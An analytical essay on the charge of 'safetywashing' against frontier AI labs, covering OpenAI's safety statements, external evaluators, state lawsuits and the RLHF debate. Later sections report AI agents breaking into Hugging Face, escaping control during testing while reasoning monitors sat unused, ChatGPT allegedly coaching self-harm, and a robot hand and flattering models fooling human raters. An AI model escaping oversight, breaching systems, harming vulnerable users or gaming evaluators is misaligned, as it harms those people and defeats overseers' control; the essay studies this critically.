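# Frontier AI labs' broad use of "safety" and the accusation of safetywashing

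## What the accusation of safetywashing says

Safetywashing means presenting a company, a product or a piece of research as doing more for AI safety than it does. Since 2022 critics have used the word mostly against frontier labs, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. Most of these critics worry mainly about existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI wipes out humanity or that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

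People use "AI safety" in two senses, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them. In the wide sense, it means preventing any harm from AI systems. A chatbot that leaks personal data, shows sexual material to a child or invents a medical fact is unsafe, and fixing it is safety work. OpenAI's April 2023 statement on safety uses the phrase this way, covering child protection, privacy and factual accuracy. In the narrow sense, it means preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Gabriel Alfour's *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* (2026) assumes the narrow sense when it says that caring about extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "de facto" makes a person part of the "AI Safety" community.

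Both uses of "safety" are ordinary English. A developer who stops a chatbot from coaching a teenager in self-harm has made the system safer by any normal standard, but may have done nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. The accusation starts from the worry that a lab builds a reputation for safety in one sense of the word and relies on it in the other.

### From butterflies to APIs

The model for the word is "greenwashing", which is what environmentalists call it when a company misleadingly presents itself or its products as kinder to the environment than they are. Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post of 1 July on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on existential risk from AI write, opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements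 about it. (The figures seem to come from a book hostile to Chevron, and a footnote warns that they may mislead.)

In a milder example, hotels put up signs asking guests to reuse their towels, which saves water and also saves the hotel money. Scholl guesses that the signs do a little net good and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. On this account, greenwashing requires only that the main motive differ from the one on display, so it can occur even when nobody lies and the product is useful.

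Scholl then turns to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. The field was attracting money and attention, so more people had reason to present their projects as alignment work. Scholl's example is an unnamed company that had just launched with the aim of training models to use every API in the world. (An API is the channel through which one program operates another.) The company described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood it, the company argued that the product would collect feedback about people's preferences, and that people often wish AI systems could act in the physical world more easily. Scholl guessed, based only on the company's website, that the project made safety worse.

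The original example is therefore about capabilities, meaning what a model can do, being presented as alignment, and not about bias, offensive text or content moderation. One commenter doubted that such a claim could fool any smart person who looked at it closely. The commenter thought its real use was to signal membership of the AI safety camp, and that its absurdity would not hurt the company unless someone objected.

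The word may be older than Scholl's post. Scholl had searched LessWrong and Google beforehand and found little, but a commenter remembered hearing "safety-washing" a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. If the memory is right, the word circulated first among people who study harms such as discrimination, and later users of the word would treat that work as the decoy.

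### How one word came to carry three charges

The idea that companies use "safety" as a decoy entered the accusation on 13 January 2023, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that counts AI among its main causes. Its author had drafted it before noticing Scholl's and defined safetywashing more broadly, as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. A company might talk about "safety" when it means that its model is "un-biased and not-hateful". It might set up a safety team and show it off to journalists but give it little power. Or it might choose whichever theory of safety suited its business.

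The author worried partly that such talk could lead people who want to reduce the danger to work for, or fund, a company that adds to it. A company that already has a reputation for safety also has less reason to spend money on actual safety work.

That leaves one word covering three complaints, and a lab could be guilty of any one of them while innocent of the others.

Scholl's API company is an example of relabelling capability gains, where a developer makes a model more able or more useful and presents the change as making it safer. In principle, researchers can test for this by measuring whether safety improves more than it would from greater ability alone. "Safetywashing", a 2024 benchmark paper, set out to do this.

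The phrase "un-biased and not-hateful" points to the relabelling of other work. A company does reduce bias or offensive output and calls this safety, and the public mistakes it for work on existential risk. Whether this accusation holds depends on what labs list under "safety" in their documents and whether a reasonable reader would be misled, which measurements of the model can't settle.

One form of the accusation is that a lab's safety work is a token effort, such as a showpiece team. Critics who make this charge accept that the work is aimed at existential risk but say it is too small or too weak to affect what the company does. Relevant evidence includes budgets, staffing, and what happens when a safety commitment conflicts with a launch date. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, reported in *AI companies are testing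 the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) that in such conflicts the commitments "seem to give way". One of its cases is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project reads OpenAI's own framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals nobody intended) at that rating, and it classifies the release as evading the rules.

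### Who gets to say what safety is

The first person to reply to the January 2023 post disputed the analogy. The commenter argued that an outsider can look up a company's carbon emissions or how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so nobody can say objectively that a lab is doing it wrong. The commenter added that work on bias is relevant to safety anyway, since a developer who hopes to make a future AI harmless needs to learn how to make current AI harmless. They also feared that the word "safetywashing" would become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view of the best approach.

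The post's author accepted the point about bludgeons but doubted that the right approach to climate or humane farming is so obvious either. The author distinguished three kinds of people who work on bias. The first wants to avoid killing everyone and thinks that learning to stop a model from saying sexist things is practice for that. The second simply thinks sexism matters, which the author considered admirable but only accidentally helpful in reducing existential risk. The third finds AI safety hard but knows how to do something about sexism, so does that and calls it AI "safety". The author thought only the third was likely to cause confusion and perhaps harm.

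The objector then described a fourth person, and admitted to sharing this one's opinions. This researcher has looked into the risks and takes misalignment seriously, believing it could cause anything from more sexism to many deaths through faulty weapons or medical systems. But the researcher finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction flimsy and thinks work on that risk is a waste of time, so the team works on harms from existing systems. The objector asked why people who are "literally working on making AI safer" shouldn't call their work AI safety.

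The accuser seems to have no good reply to that. The fourth researcher conceals nothing and uses the phrase in its plain meaning, and the harms in question affect real people now. If a reader mistakes the work for protection against extinction, the ambiguous phrase is to blame, at least until the researcher starts taking advantage of the mistake. The objection is much weaker against the other two charges. People can check whether a safety team can delay a launch, or whether the company would have needed a "safety" technique for its product anyway, without knowing the correct approach to safety.

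Sorting people by motive has a further drawback, as a LessWrong discussion in August 2025 showed. A commenter complained that two of the six papers from the latest round of Anthropic's safety research fellowship were not about safety. One mostly documented how reasoning models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. The other gave a method for training models without human labels, described in its abstract as a way to improve frontier models. One defender denied that this was safetywashing, arguing that at least four of the six papers were aimed at safety and that the word implies intent, so "accidental safetywashing" made about as much sense as accidental first-degree murder. Another defender, who knew several of the researchers, regarded the word as a personal attack and was confident that they cared about safety.

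A critic replied that nobody had alleged a conscious scheme. The critic defined safetywashing as research at an AI company that the company's financial and reputational incentives have substantially skewed, and said the researchers may well have hidden the skew from themselves, as statisticians at a tobacco firm presumably did. This definition fits the towel signs, where Scholl had allowed for sincerity from the start. It also makes the charge very difficult to refute, because showing that the researchers are sincere no longer answers it. The critic conceded that such cases are "generally hard to judge".

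### Two proposed remedies

If the problem is an ambiguous phrase, people could use a clearer one. Under Scholl's post, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher concerned with existential risk, urged people to say "existential safety" or "x-safety" more often. The January 2023 author made the same suggestion, and the objector who had worried about bludgeons liked it, a rare point of agreement in these threads. But another commenter there thought the labs had already got round it. The commenter said that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had teams devoted to existential safety, that these teams had placated people who ought to have been alarmed, and that this should be called "existential safety washing". A narrower term addresses the relabelling of other work but not token effort.

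Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, proposed the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire that researchers attach to any paper they claim will reduce existential risk. They have to explain how the paper would do so and give evidence that it does more than advance capabilities.

The sheets reminded one critic of the safety questionnaires that psychology students complete before running an experiment. Everyone did what they had planned anyway, then bent the answers to fit just before the deadline. The critic pointed to a sheet attached to a paper on machine forecasting, where the stated argument was that better forecasts would help political leaders handle the turbulence AI creates. The critic, who had spent about two years building a forecasting platform for AI questions before giving it up as irrelevant to alignment, said that a story this abstract could be told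 about almost any AI paper. The critic concluded that regular use of the sheets would increase safetywashing by pressing researchers with nothing to say about safety into saying something.

An employee of Hendrycks answered that without the sheet, the forecasting team would have told funders the same story in conversation, adjusted to each listener. The sheet forces people who write capability papers either to admit what they are doing or to commit to a "contorted and falsifiable argument". The employee would require it only of papers that seek AI safety money or claim to be about AI safety. The exchange rather favours the employee, since the sheet had put the forecasting argument in writing, where the critic could attack it. That benefit depends on somebody reading the sheets critically, which funders in a hurry may not do.

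### The accusation in 2026

In an essay published on 12 March 2026, which links to Scholl's post, Alfour applied the complaint to the outside bodies that test labs' models for dangerous capabilities. The main ones are METR and Apollo Research, which both began as non-profits, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Alfour argued that their tests, usually called evaluations or "evals", make sense only if a law stops companies from releasing models that fail, and knew of no model that an outside evaluation had ever blocked, postponed or constrained. Alfour also argued that evaluators reverse the burden of proof, because the public now has to show that a particular model is dangerous, when a company that may be about to kill everyone should have to show that it won't.

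Alfour argues that the evaluators are not independent either. Labs decide when evaluators get access to a model and what they may disclose, and staff move back and forth between labs and evaluators. The evaluators' silence about extinction is then taken as a neutral opinion that nothing is urgent. This is a version of the token-effort charge in which the lab gets credit for somebody else's work. Alfour has a stake in the argument as an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence. The essay recommends ControlAI to funders as a better use of their money.

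METR had already stated in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it never meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. This clears METR of overselling itself, but METR also concedes much of what Alfour says about how little oversight the labs have had to submit to.

Several readers thought the essay overreached. In response to its flat statement that no regulation requires outside audits or action on their results, commenters cited the EU's AI Act, whose code of practice calls for external evaluation of systemic risks, and state laws in California, New York and Texas. Others argued that legislators find it easier to mandate a test that already exists. One pointed to American drug law as a comparison, which made manufacturers prove safety and efficacy only in 1962, after decades of weaker rules and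 a public scandal. The commenters were right that regulation exists, but none of them named a model that an evaluation had stopped.

Critics extended the accusation to incident reports after agents running on OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), monitors that read the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody was running them during the evaluations. Investigators working with METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined roughly 1,300 transcripts.

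A LessWrong post from later in 2026 treated that sort of cooperation as part of the problem. Its author saw a "dilettante attitude" to safety in recent OpenAI and Anthropic reports on incidents and alignment, and complained that labs decide what outside investigators may look at and then set the terms in which everyone discusses the results. The author conceded that the labs' efforts on AI misuse partly match their words, but called it a "simple fact" that the resources for misalignment are "very small", and argued that this undermines their whole rhetoric.

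The post gives no figure for what any lab spends on misalignment. The claims in its supporting footnote are that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is badly underfunded, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have not extended a joint effort of August 2025 to their internal models. Both complaints may be fair, but they concern cooperation between companies. A lab that neglects the Forum could be spending heavily on its own alignment team, or almost nothing.

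Lab employees have offered a different kind of evidence of good faith. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 of them, including chief scientists and founders, had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The LessWrong author praised the statement but thought signing it required little sacrifice, since its wording commits no signatory to anything that their employer's conduct would visibly contradict. Signals that require more sacrifice would be stronger evidence, and the author estimated the chance that at least one frontier lab would send each of them within a year: 20% for publishing an account of an incident before an outsider discovers it, 10% for giving up all approval rights over what external evaluators publish, and 1% for consistent public support of an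 American bill to pause capability development, conditional on an international agreement.

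## What labs' own documents count as safety

Whether a lab passes off other work as protection against extinction depends partly on what it has publicly said "safety" includes. OpenAI's statement *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), about a thousand words long, drew a complaint from the existential-risk side within days. The company has since described safety differently.

OpenAI published the statement on 5 April 2023, hours after President Biden had told AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amid 'hallucinations,' OpenAI details how it's striving to improve the accuracy* (2023). 101feeds' *Amidst controversies, OpenAI insists safety is mission critical* (2023) reports that, in the space of a week, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others had called for a six-month pause in developing models like GPT-4, Italy had banned ChatGPT, and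 someone had complained about misinformation to the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency. OpenAI therefore had to reassure several audiences, most of which were not thinking about superintelligence.

### The April 2023 statement, part by part

OpenAI's statement begins with what the company does before releasing a system. It runs tests, asks outside experts for feedback, builds monitoring, and adjusts the model's behaviour with techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. After GPT-4 finished training, staff spent more than six months making it "safer and more aligned" before the public release. Near the end of the statement, OpenAI describes what seems to be the same period as a wait to understand the model's "capabilities, benefits, and risks". Changing a model and studying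 it are different activities, and OpenAI doesn't say in the statement how much of the time went on each.

OpenAI also counts learning from real use as part of safety. It argues that no lab can predict every way people will use or abuse a model, so it releases models gradually and watches what happens. Customers reach the models through OpenAI's own services, which lets the company spot misuse and act on it. OpenAI adds that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

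Under "Protecting children", OpenAI sets a minimum age of 18, or 13 with a parent's approval, and says it is looking into age verification. It bans hateful, harassing, violent and adult content. When users try to upload known child sexual abuse material to its image tools, software from the charity Thorn detects it, and OpenAI reports it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI also says in this section that GPT-4 is 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It gives no starting rate, so the drop could be from 50% of such requests to 9%, or from 5% to just under 1%. Although the figure appears under a heading about children, it covers all disallowed content.

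OpenAI says it protects privacy by removing personal information from training data "where feasible", training models to refuse requests for private individuals' details, and responding to people who ask it to delete their data. It also reports that GPT-4 is 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, largely because users flagged wrong answers. Factual accuracy is arguably a safety matter, since a wrong answer about a drug dose can hurt someone, but it is also something every customer wants, and truthfulness scores tend to rise with general ability.

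The sentence most relevant to the relabelling of capability gains is in the last part, on further research. OpenAI believes that improving safety and capabilities "should go hand in hand", because its most capable models follow instructions better and are easier to steer. That is a reasonable observation about the models of 2023, but it doesn't establish that a system far more able than its operators would also be easier to steer, the case that worries the company's critics.

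OpenAI's statement doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. It mentions hateful content but not bias, so the January 2023 complaint about "un-biased and not-hateful" models only half applies. It comes closest to discussing catastrophe in a closing passage, where OpenAI promises to be "increasingly cautious" with more capable models and calls for effective governance "at a global scale, so no one cuts corners to get ahead". Someone who already knew the arguments about an AI race would recognise the worry, but a parent or a privacy regulator probably wouldn't.

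### Did the silence mislead anyone?

In a weekly AI newsletter, a blogger who takes extinction from AI very seriously summed up the statement that week as "Short term only". The blogger found nothing wrong with it as a plan for short-term problems, but objected that OpenAI had presented it as its whole approach to AI safety, with no sign that its writers thought the technology might threaten humanity and no link to a second document on that subject. The blogger called it a step backwards from OpenAI's earlier statements.

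The same newsletter also gave evidence on the other side. OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether GPT-4 could pursue goals and choose its own tasks. The tests addressed the right danger, though the blogger thought them inadequate, partly because OpenAI gave the model further capabilities after they ended. A defender of the company pointed out that its older post on alignment research was still online, and suggested that OpenAI was keeping two problems separate. The blogger replied that a single tweet reaffirming OpenAI's commitment to both would clear up most of the confusion.

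In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in "Planning for AGI and beyond" that the company would operate as if the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) were existential. That December its head of preparedness submitted the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) to a Senate forum, describing OpenAI's approach to safety "with a specific focus on catastrophic risk". The same month OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for dangerous abilities. The journalist Anna Tong reported that the company committed to deploying its latest technology only if it considered the technology safe in areas such as cybersecurity and nuclear threats, and that it gave its board the power to reverse executives' decisions.

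The April statement is therefore a poor example of relabelling other work. That charge holds only if readers mistake work on child protection or privacy for work on existential risk, and nothing in the statement encourages that mistake. The statement doesn't mention existential risk, and readers who knew of the subject would notice its absence, as the blogger did. The fair complaint is that the company believed its technology might end in catastrophe, and discussed this with senators and on other pages of its website, but neither mentioned nor linked to it when telling the general public about its "approach to AI safety".

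### How OpenAI's list changed

By May 2024 OpenAI was listing catastrophic risks first, though not under that name. The *OpenAI safety update* (2024), published for a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul, lists ten practices. The first is testing before release under the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI would not release a model whose risk it rated above "Medium" until safeguards had brought the rating down to that level or lower. Alignment and safety research comes second, followed by monitoring for abuse and a "systematic approach" to safety at every stage of a model's life. Protecting children is fifth and election integrity sixth. The seventh item mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alongside research on how AI might affect jobs. The last three are security, work with governments, and the board's oversight of decisions.

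The order may mean little, since OpenAI attaches no weights or budgets to the ten items and calls child protection "a critical focus" even in fifth place. The second item is more revealing because OpenAI openly credits capability for part of the safety gain it reports. OpenAI says its models have become significantly safer, and the first reason it gives is "building smarter models", which make fewer factual errors and are less likely to produce harmful content even when users try to trick them. Its investment in alignment and safety research comes second. The update doesn't separate the two effects, so readers can't tell from it what the safety research itself achieved.

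In 2025 came a much longer and more philosophical account, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. It defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", and sorts failures under three headings:

- human misuse, from phishing and propaganda to attacks that cause harm "at a new scale";
- misaligned AI, where a system acts against human values, instructions or intent, and might "undermine human control";
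- societal disruption, such as rising inequality or authoritarian states pulling ahead.

Children, privacy and factual accuracy no longer have their own headings, and the only bias mentioned is political bias, as an example of misuse. OpenAI has added loss of control, including systems that might copy themselves or change their own objectives, and insists that people must still be able to intervene. It still doesn't mention extinction by name, but it says the harms range up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", which is close to a textbook definition of existential risk, so it would be unfair to describe the document as concerned only with the short term.

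It is more open to the other relabelling charge. OpenAI explains that it used to picture AGI arriving in a single jump, so holding back early systems made sense, as it did at first with GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On that view, it writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This turns the 2023 remarks about real-world use into a principle under which releasing a product counts as safety work.

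The argument is respectable if progress is continuous, and OpenAI admits that people saw the launch of ChatGPT as a setback or a learning opportunity depending on which kind of progress they expected. But the argument relies heavily on the forecast of continuous progress, and it supports what a company with products to sell would do anyway. OpenAI also concedes that it has "yet to fully understand, measure, and leverage" the relationship between capabilities, safety and alignment.

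Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on its technical approach to AGI safety limits its scope in the first paragraph to risks that could significantly harm humanity. This excludes matters such as whether a chatbot is polite. The paper then concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

### Counting topics across seven companies

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) uses keyword searches to survey technical reports and model documentation from 2022 to 2025 for seven families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek. The keywords covered topics such as toxicity, sexual content, cybersecurity, factual accuracy and addiction. Discrimination and hate speech were a primary concern from the beginning. Harmful content and malicious use also appeared early, and attention to cybersecurity and to chemical, biological, radiological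 and nuclear weapons grew over the last two years of the period.

They themselves think the labs' idea of safety is too narrow because developers neglect two harms of relying too heavily on chatbots: deskilling, where people lose abilities they no longer practise, and addiction. They found the same neglect at research conferences. Among roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI venues in 2025, their search found ten on cognitive and mental health. Across all the years it covered, it found two on addiction and none on deskilling.

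Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the pattern. The law already forbids some harms, such as discrimination. Companies profit when users trust a product and feel comfortable with it. Offensive text is easy to spot in a single output, unlike dependence, which builds up over many conversations. Researchers go where progress comes quickly, and academics follow the industry that has the money and computing power. Chalkidis and Søgaard say the list rests heavily on their own perception, and the survey doesn't test it. The list explains the attention to hate speech better than the growth in weapons testing, which does little to make an ordinary user comfortable. Companies' pledge in Seoul to publish safety frameworks may account for some of that growth.

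If the commercial explanation is right, it partly supports the critics of safetywashing, because it means that labs worked first on the harms that would have embarrassed them or driven away customers. But a self-interested motive doesn't make the work worthless, as with the hotel towel signs.

The survey can't show how much of the labs' safety work concerns existential risk. It did not search for loss of control, even though it started from a published classification of AI risks that includes that category. It counted a topic as "considered" if a company discussed it, tested for it or said it meant to reduce the risk, so a passing sentence could count as much as a year of research. Longer documents are also more likely to contain any given word.

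### The case for the broad label

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that people should use "AI safety" in its wide sense. They propose that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition, which they call the Safety Conception, covers bias, privacy and misinformation, as well as bioterrorism and AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

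The philosophers say most researchers would probably accept the definition if asked, and they quote similar wording from an influential 2016 research agenda and from the US government's AI Safety Institute. But many researchers talk as if the field were about catastrophes from future systems, and treat bias or privacy as marginal. The philosophers think this matters because a field's boundaries affect who works with whom, what gets funded and which experts politicians listen to. So they ask which concept of safety would serve best, a method known as conceptual engineering.

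They argue that work on current harms overlaps with work on catastrophic risks. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, could help detect deception by an advanced system and could also show whether a present-day system discriminates in its decisions. A safety evaluation may test for both hate speech and instructions on making dangerous chemicals. They also argue that if all harm reduction counts as safety, people setting priorities have to compare projects on their merits and can't dismiss some by definition. Neither author dismisses the risk of catastrophe, and Kirk-Giannini has co-written work arguing that advanced AI could be dangerous in its own right.

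This is a good answer to the claim that bias research isn't "really" AI safety, and it shows that the objector in the 2023 forum thread was right. The narrow usage can also mislead people. A parent who reads that a chatbot comes from a safety-focused company may assume that someone there has considered the risks to children.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for the Safety Conception is a weaker answer to critics who accept the work but find the word confusing. They are defining a field of research, and a field can be broad without misleading people. Medicine is broad, but nobody expects a dermatologist to treat heart disease. When a company says "we invest heavily in safety", it is making a claim about itself, and the broader the word, the less anyone can learn from that claim about a particular danger. People also need to know which harm each project addresses before they can compare projects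 on their merits. Critch's narrower term, "existential safety", is compatible with everything in the Safety Conception.

The definition also strengthens the complaint about the April 2023 "approach to AI safety". If AI safety covers both catastrophic and social harm, an approach that addresses only social harm is incomplete by the broad standard as well as the narrow one. The definition also judges projects by their aims, regardless of their results, so Scholl's API company might qualify if its founders were sincere. The Safety Conception therefore can't rule out capability gains relabelled as safety, because doing so requires evidence about effects.

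### Eight states sue over ChatGPT's safety

On 14 October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it fails to protect children adequately. The suits challenge an assumption made by critics who treat child protection as the easy part of safety, which labs can do well and then use to deflect criticism. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, summarises the accusations: ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, while posing as a compassionate friend to vulnerable users and teenagers. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. Several of these are mental-health harms that Chalkidis and Søgaard found neglected in the labs' documents.

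The suits rest on consumer-protection law, so what OpenAI told its customers matters as much as what ChatGPT did. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska invokes its laws on consumer protection, deceptive trade practices and the design of online services for children, and claims that OpenAI misled the public into believing ChatGPT was a safe tool. The states together say that OpenAI led people to think the product underwent adequate safety testing. A deception claim also does not require an agreed standard of good AI safety, because the company is judged against its own assurances.

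OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual content, and the AP noted that all the allegations may date from before then. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. The week before the suits, Common Sense Media, which monitors children's media, reported that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. In AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), Common Sense Media's research director questioned that statistic because a chatbot can do a student's homework in seconds.

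The state attorneys general suing OpenAI go beyond product safety. They use "safety" as broadly as OpenAI does and want to hold the company to that broad meaning. Idaho's complaint lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the consequences of OpenAI's conduct, alongside lost loved ones and cyberattacks. Arkansas is seeking a pause on advanced model testing as well as $10,000 per violation, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some of the states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be shown.

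California went further in a separate suit in November over the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's statements about its testing. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that the company admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These unproven claims concern loss of control, the danger that OpenAI left out of its April 2023 statement.

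## Whether RLHF and product hardening count as safety progress

OpenAI's April 2023 statement lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) among the company's safety measures. RLHF also helped turn text predictors into chatbots that people pay for, so it is an obvious example for critics who suspect labs of relabelling capability gains as safety. But several researchers who developed it at OpenAI were working on alignment, and one of them has defended the work in detail.

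### How the training works

A large language model is first trained to predict text. It continues a prompt the way web pages and books tend to continue, which may not help the person who typed it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps that change this behavior.

First, people compare outputs. Suppose a user writes that their landlord has kept their deposit and asks what to do. Nearly every rater picks an answer that explains how to request a list of deductions and where to complain over one that calls the landlord a parasite and recommends throwing a brick through the window.

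Next, developers fit a reward model, r, which gives every output a score. They usually adjust it so that σ(r(A) − r(B)) matches the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a two-point lead for A gives about 88%, and a four-point lead gives about 98%. Because only the gap between scores matters, a high score predicts that raters would choose that answer over one with a lower score, but it doesn't show that the answer is good.

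Finally, developers train the language model to produce outputs that score highly on r, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

In the landlord example, training that favours A makes the model less likely to encourage a crime. It also makes the model more useful to tenants and less likely to embarrass the company that sells it. The raters expressed a single preference, and the formula doesn't separate out the part that was about safety, so nobody can tell from the method alone whether a round of RLHF was safety work or product development.

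### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in late January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, he explained why he still thought the work was worthwhile.

He believed that the simplest plausible route to alignment was to have people judge a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the model towards the actions they judged well. He also expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model might behave well until it could overpower its overseers, when it would be too late to correct it. One remedy that interested him was to give the human judges AI assistants. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical,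 so they had no interest in the approach's deeper flaws. RLHF was meant to overcome that obstacle.

Christiano argued that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by predicting its failures. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, need the same techniques RLHF uses to learn from an overseer whose judgments are expensive to collect. He thought an alignment field that avoided everything useful to industry would have no engineering experience and would struggle to put its ideas into practice.

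The main objection was that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good examples written by people, worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He argued that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then race ahead more abruptly. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and voters would oppose new ones. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

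Some critics also feared that RLHF hides problems by removing their symptoms. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that developers who lacked it would patch the same faults with cruder tricks rather than look for a deeper solution.

He asked readers to reject "a vague association" between RLHF progress and alignment progress, and said that each piece of research needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He favoured work such as training models to give correct answers where human judges can't easily check them. A company that lists RLHF under safety without naming the failure it addresses doesn't meet this standard, which comes from one of the technique's main developers.

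### The ten-billion-dollar objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to something like $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF. He also remembered defenders of RLHF claiming credit for work that probably wouldn't have happened without them, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that somebody else would have done it.

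Christiano thought RLHF had contributed much less. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and had made it easy to access, and the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He said that training on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have realized how capable the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He agreed that RLHF was bound to arrive eventually, and said the point of doing it early was to start sooner on whatever came next.

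Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than it first appeared. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, and by that measure Christiano was "probably happy to agree" to an extra $10 billion. They still disagreed about timing, though neither could check his estimate. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka's figure was eight to sixteen weeks.

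Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically and aggressively towards users, and an outside writer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF didn't produce a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since some earlier models without RLHF hadn't shown the same faults.

If Habryka was right about Sydney, his evidence that RLHF helped sell the product was also evidence that it made the product behave better. His complaint therefore differs from Scholl's about the API company, whose claim to safety seemed to lack substance. RLHF did what its developers said it would, and the dispute is over whether the improvement was worth the extra investment and competition that came with it. That depends heavily on whether the improvement lasts as models become more capable.

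### When raters can't judge

In 2023, Casper and colleagues gave technical reasons to expect that it won't. The reward model learns from human approval, so training can exploit "the difference between what is good and what is evaluated positively". In one experiment they cite, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

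Text has the same problem. In a study of machine-written summaries, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors. Programmers have overlooked security holes in code that AI assistants helped to write. Raters can also score a wrong answer higher because it sounds confident or agrees with them, although Casper and colleagues note that models flatter people even without RLHF and that it isn't clear how much RLHF adds.

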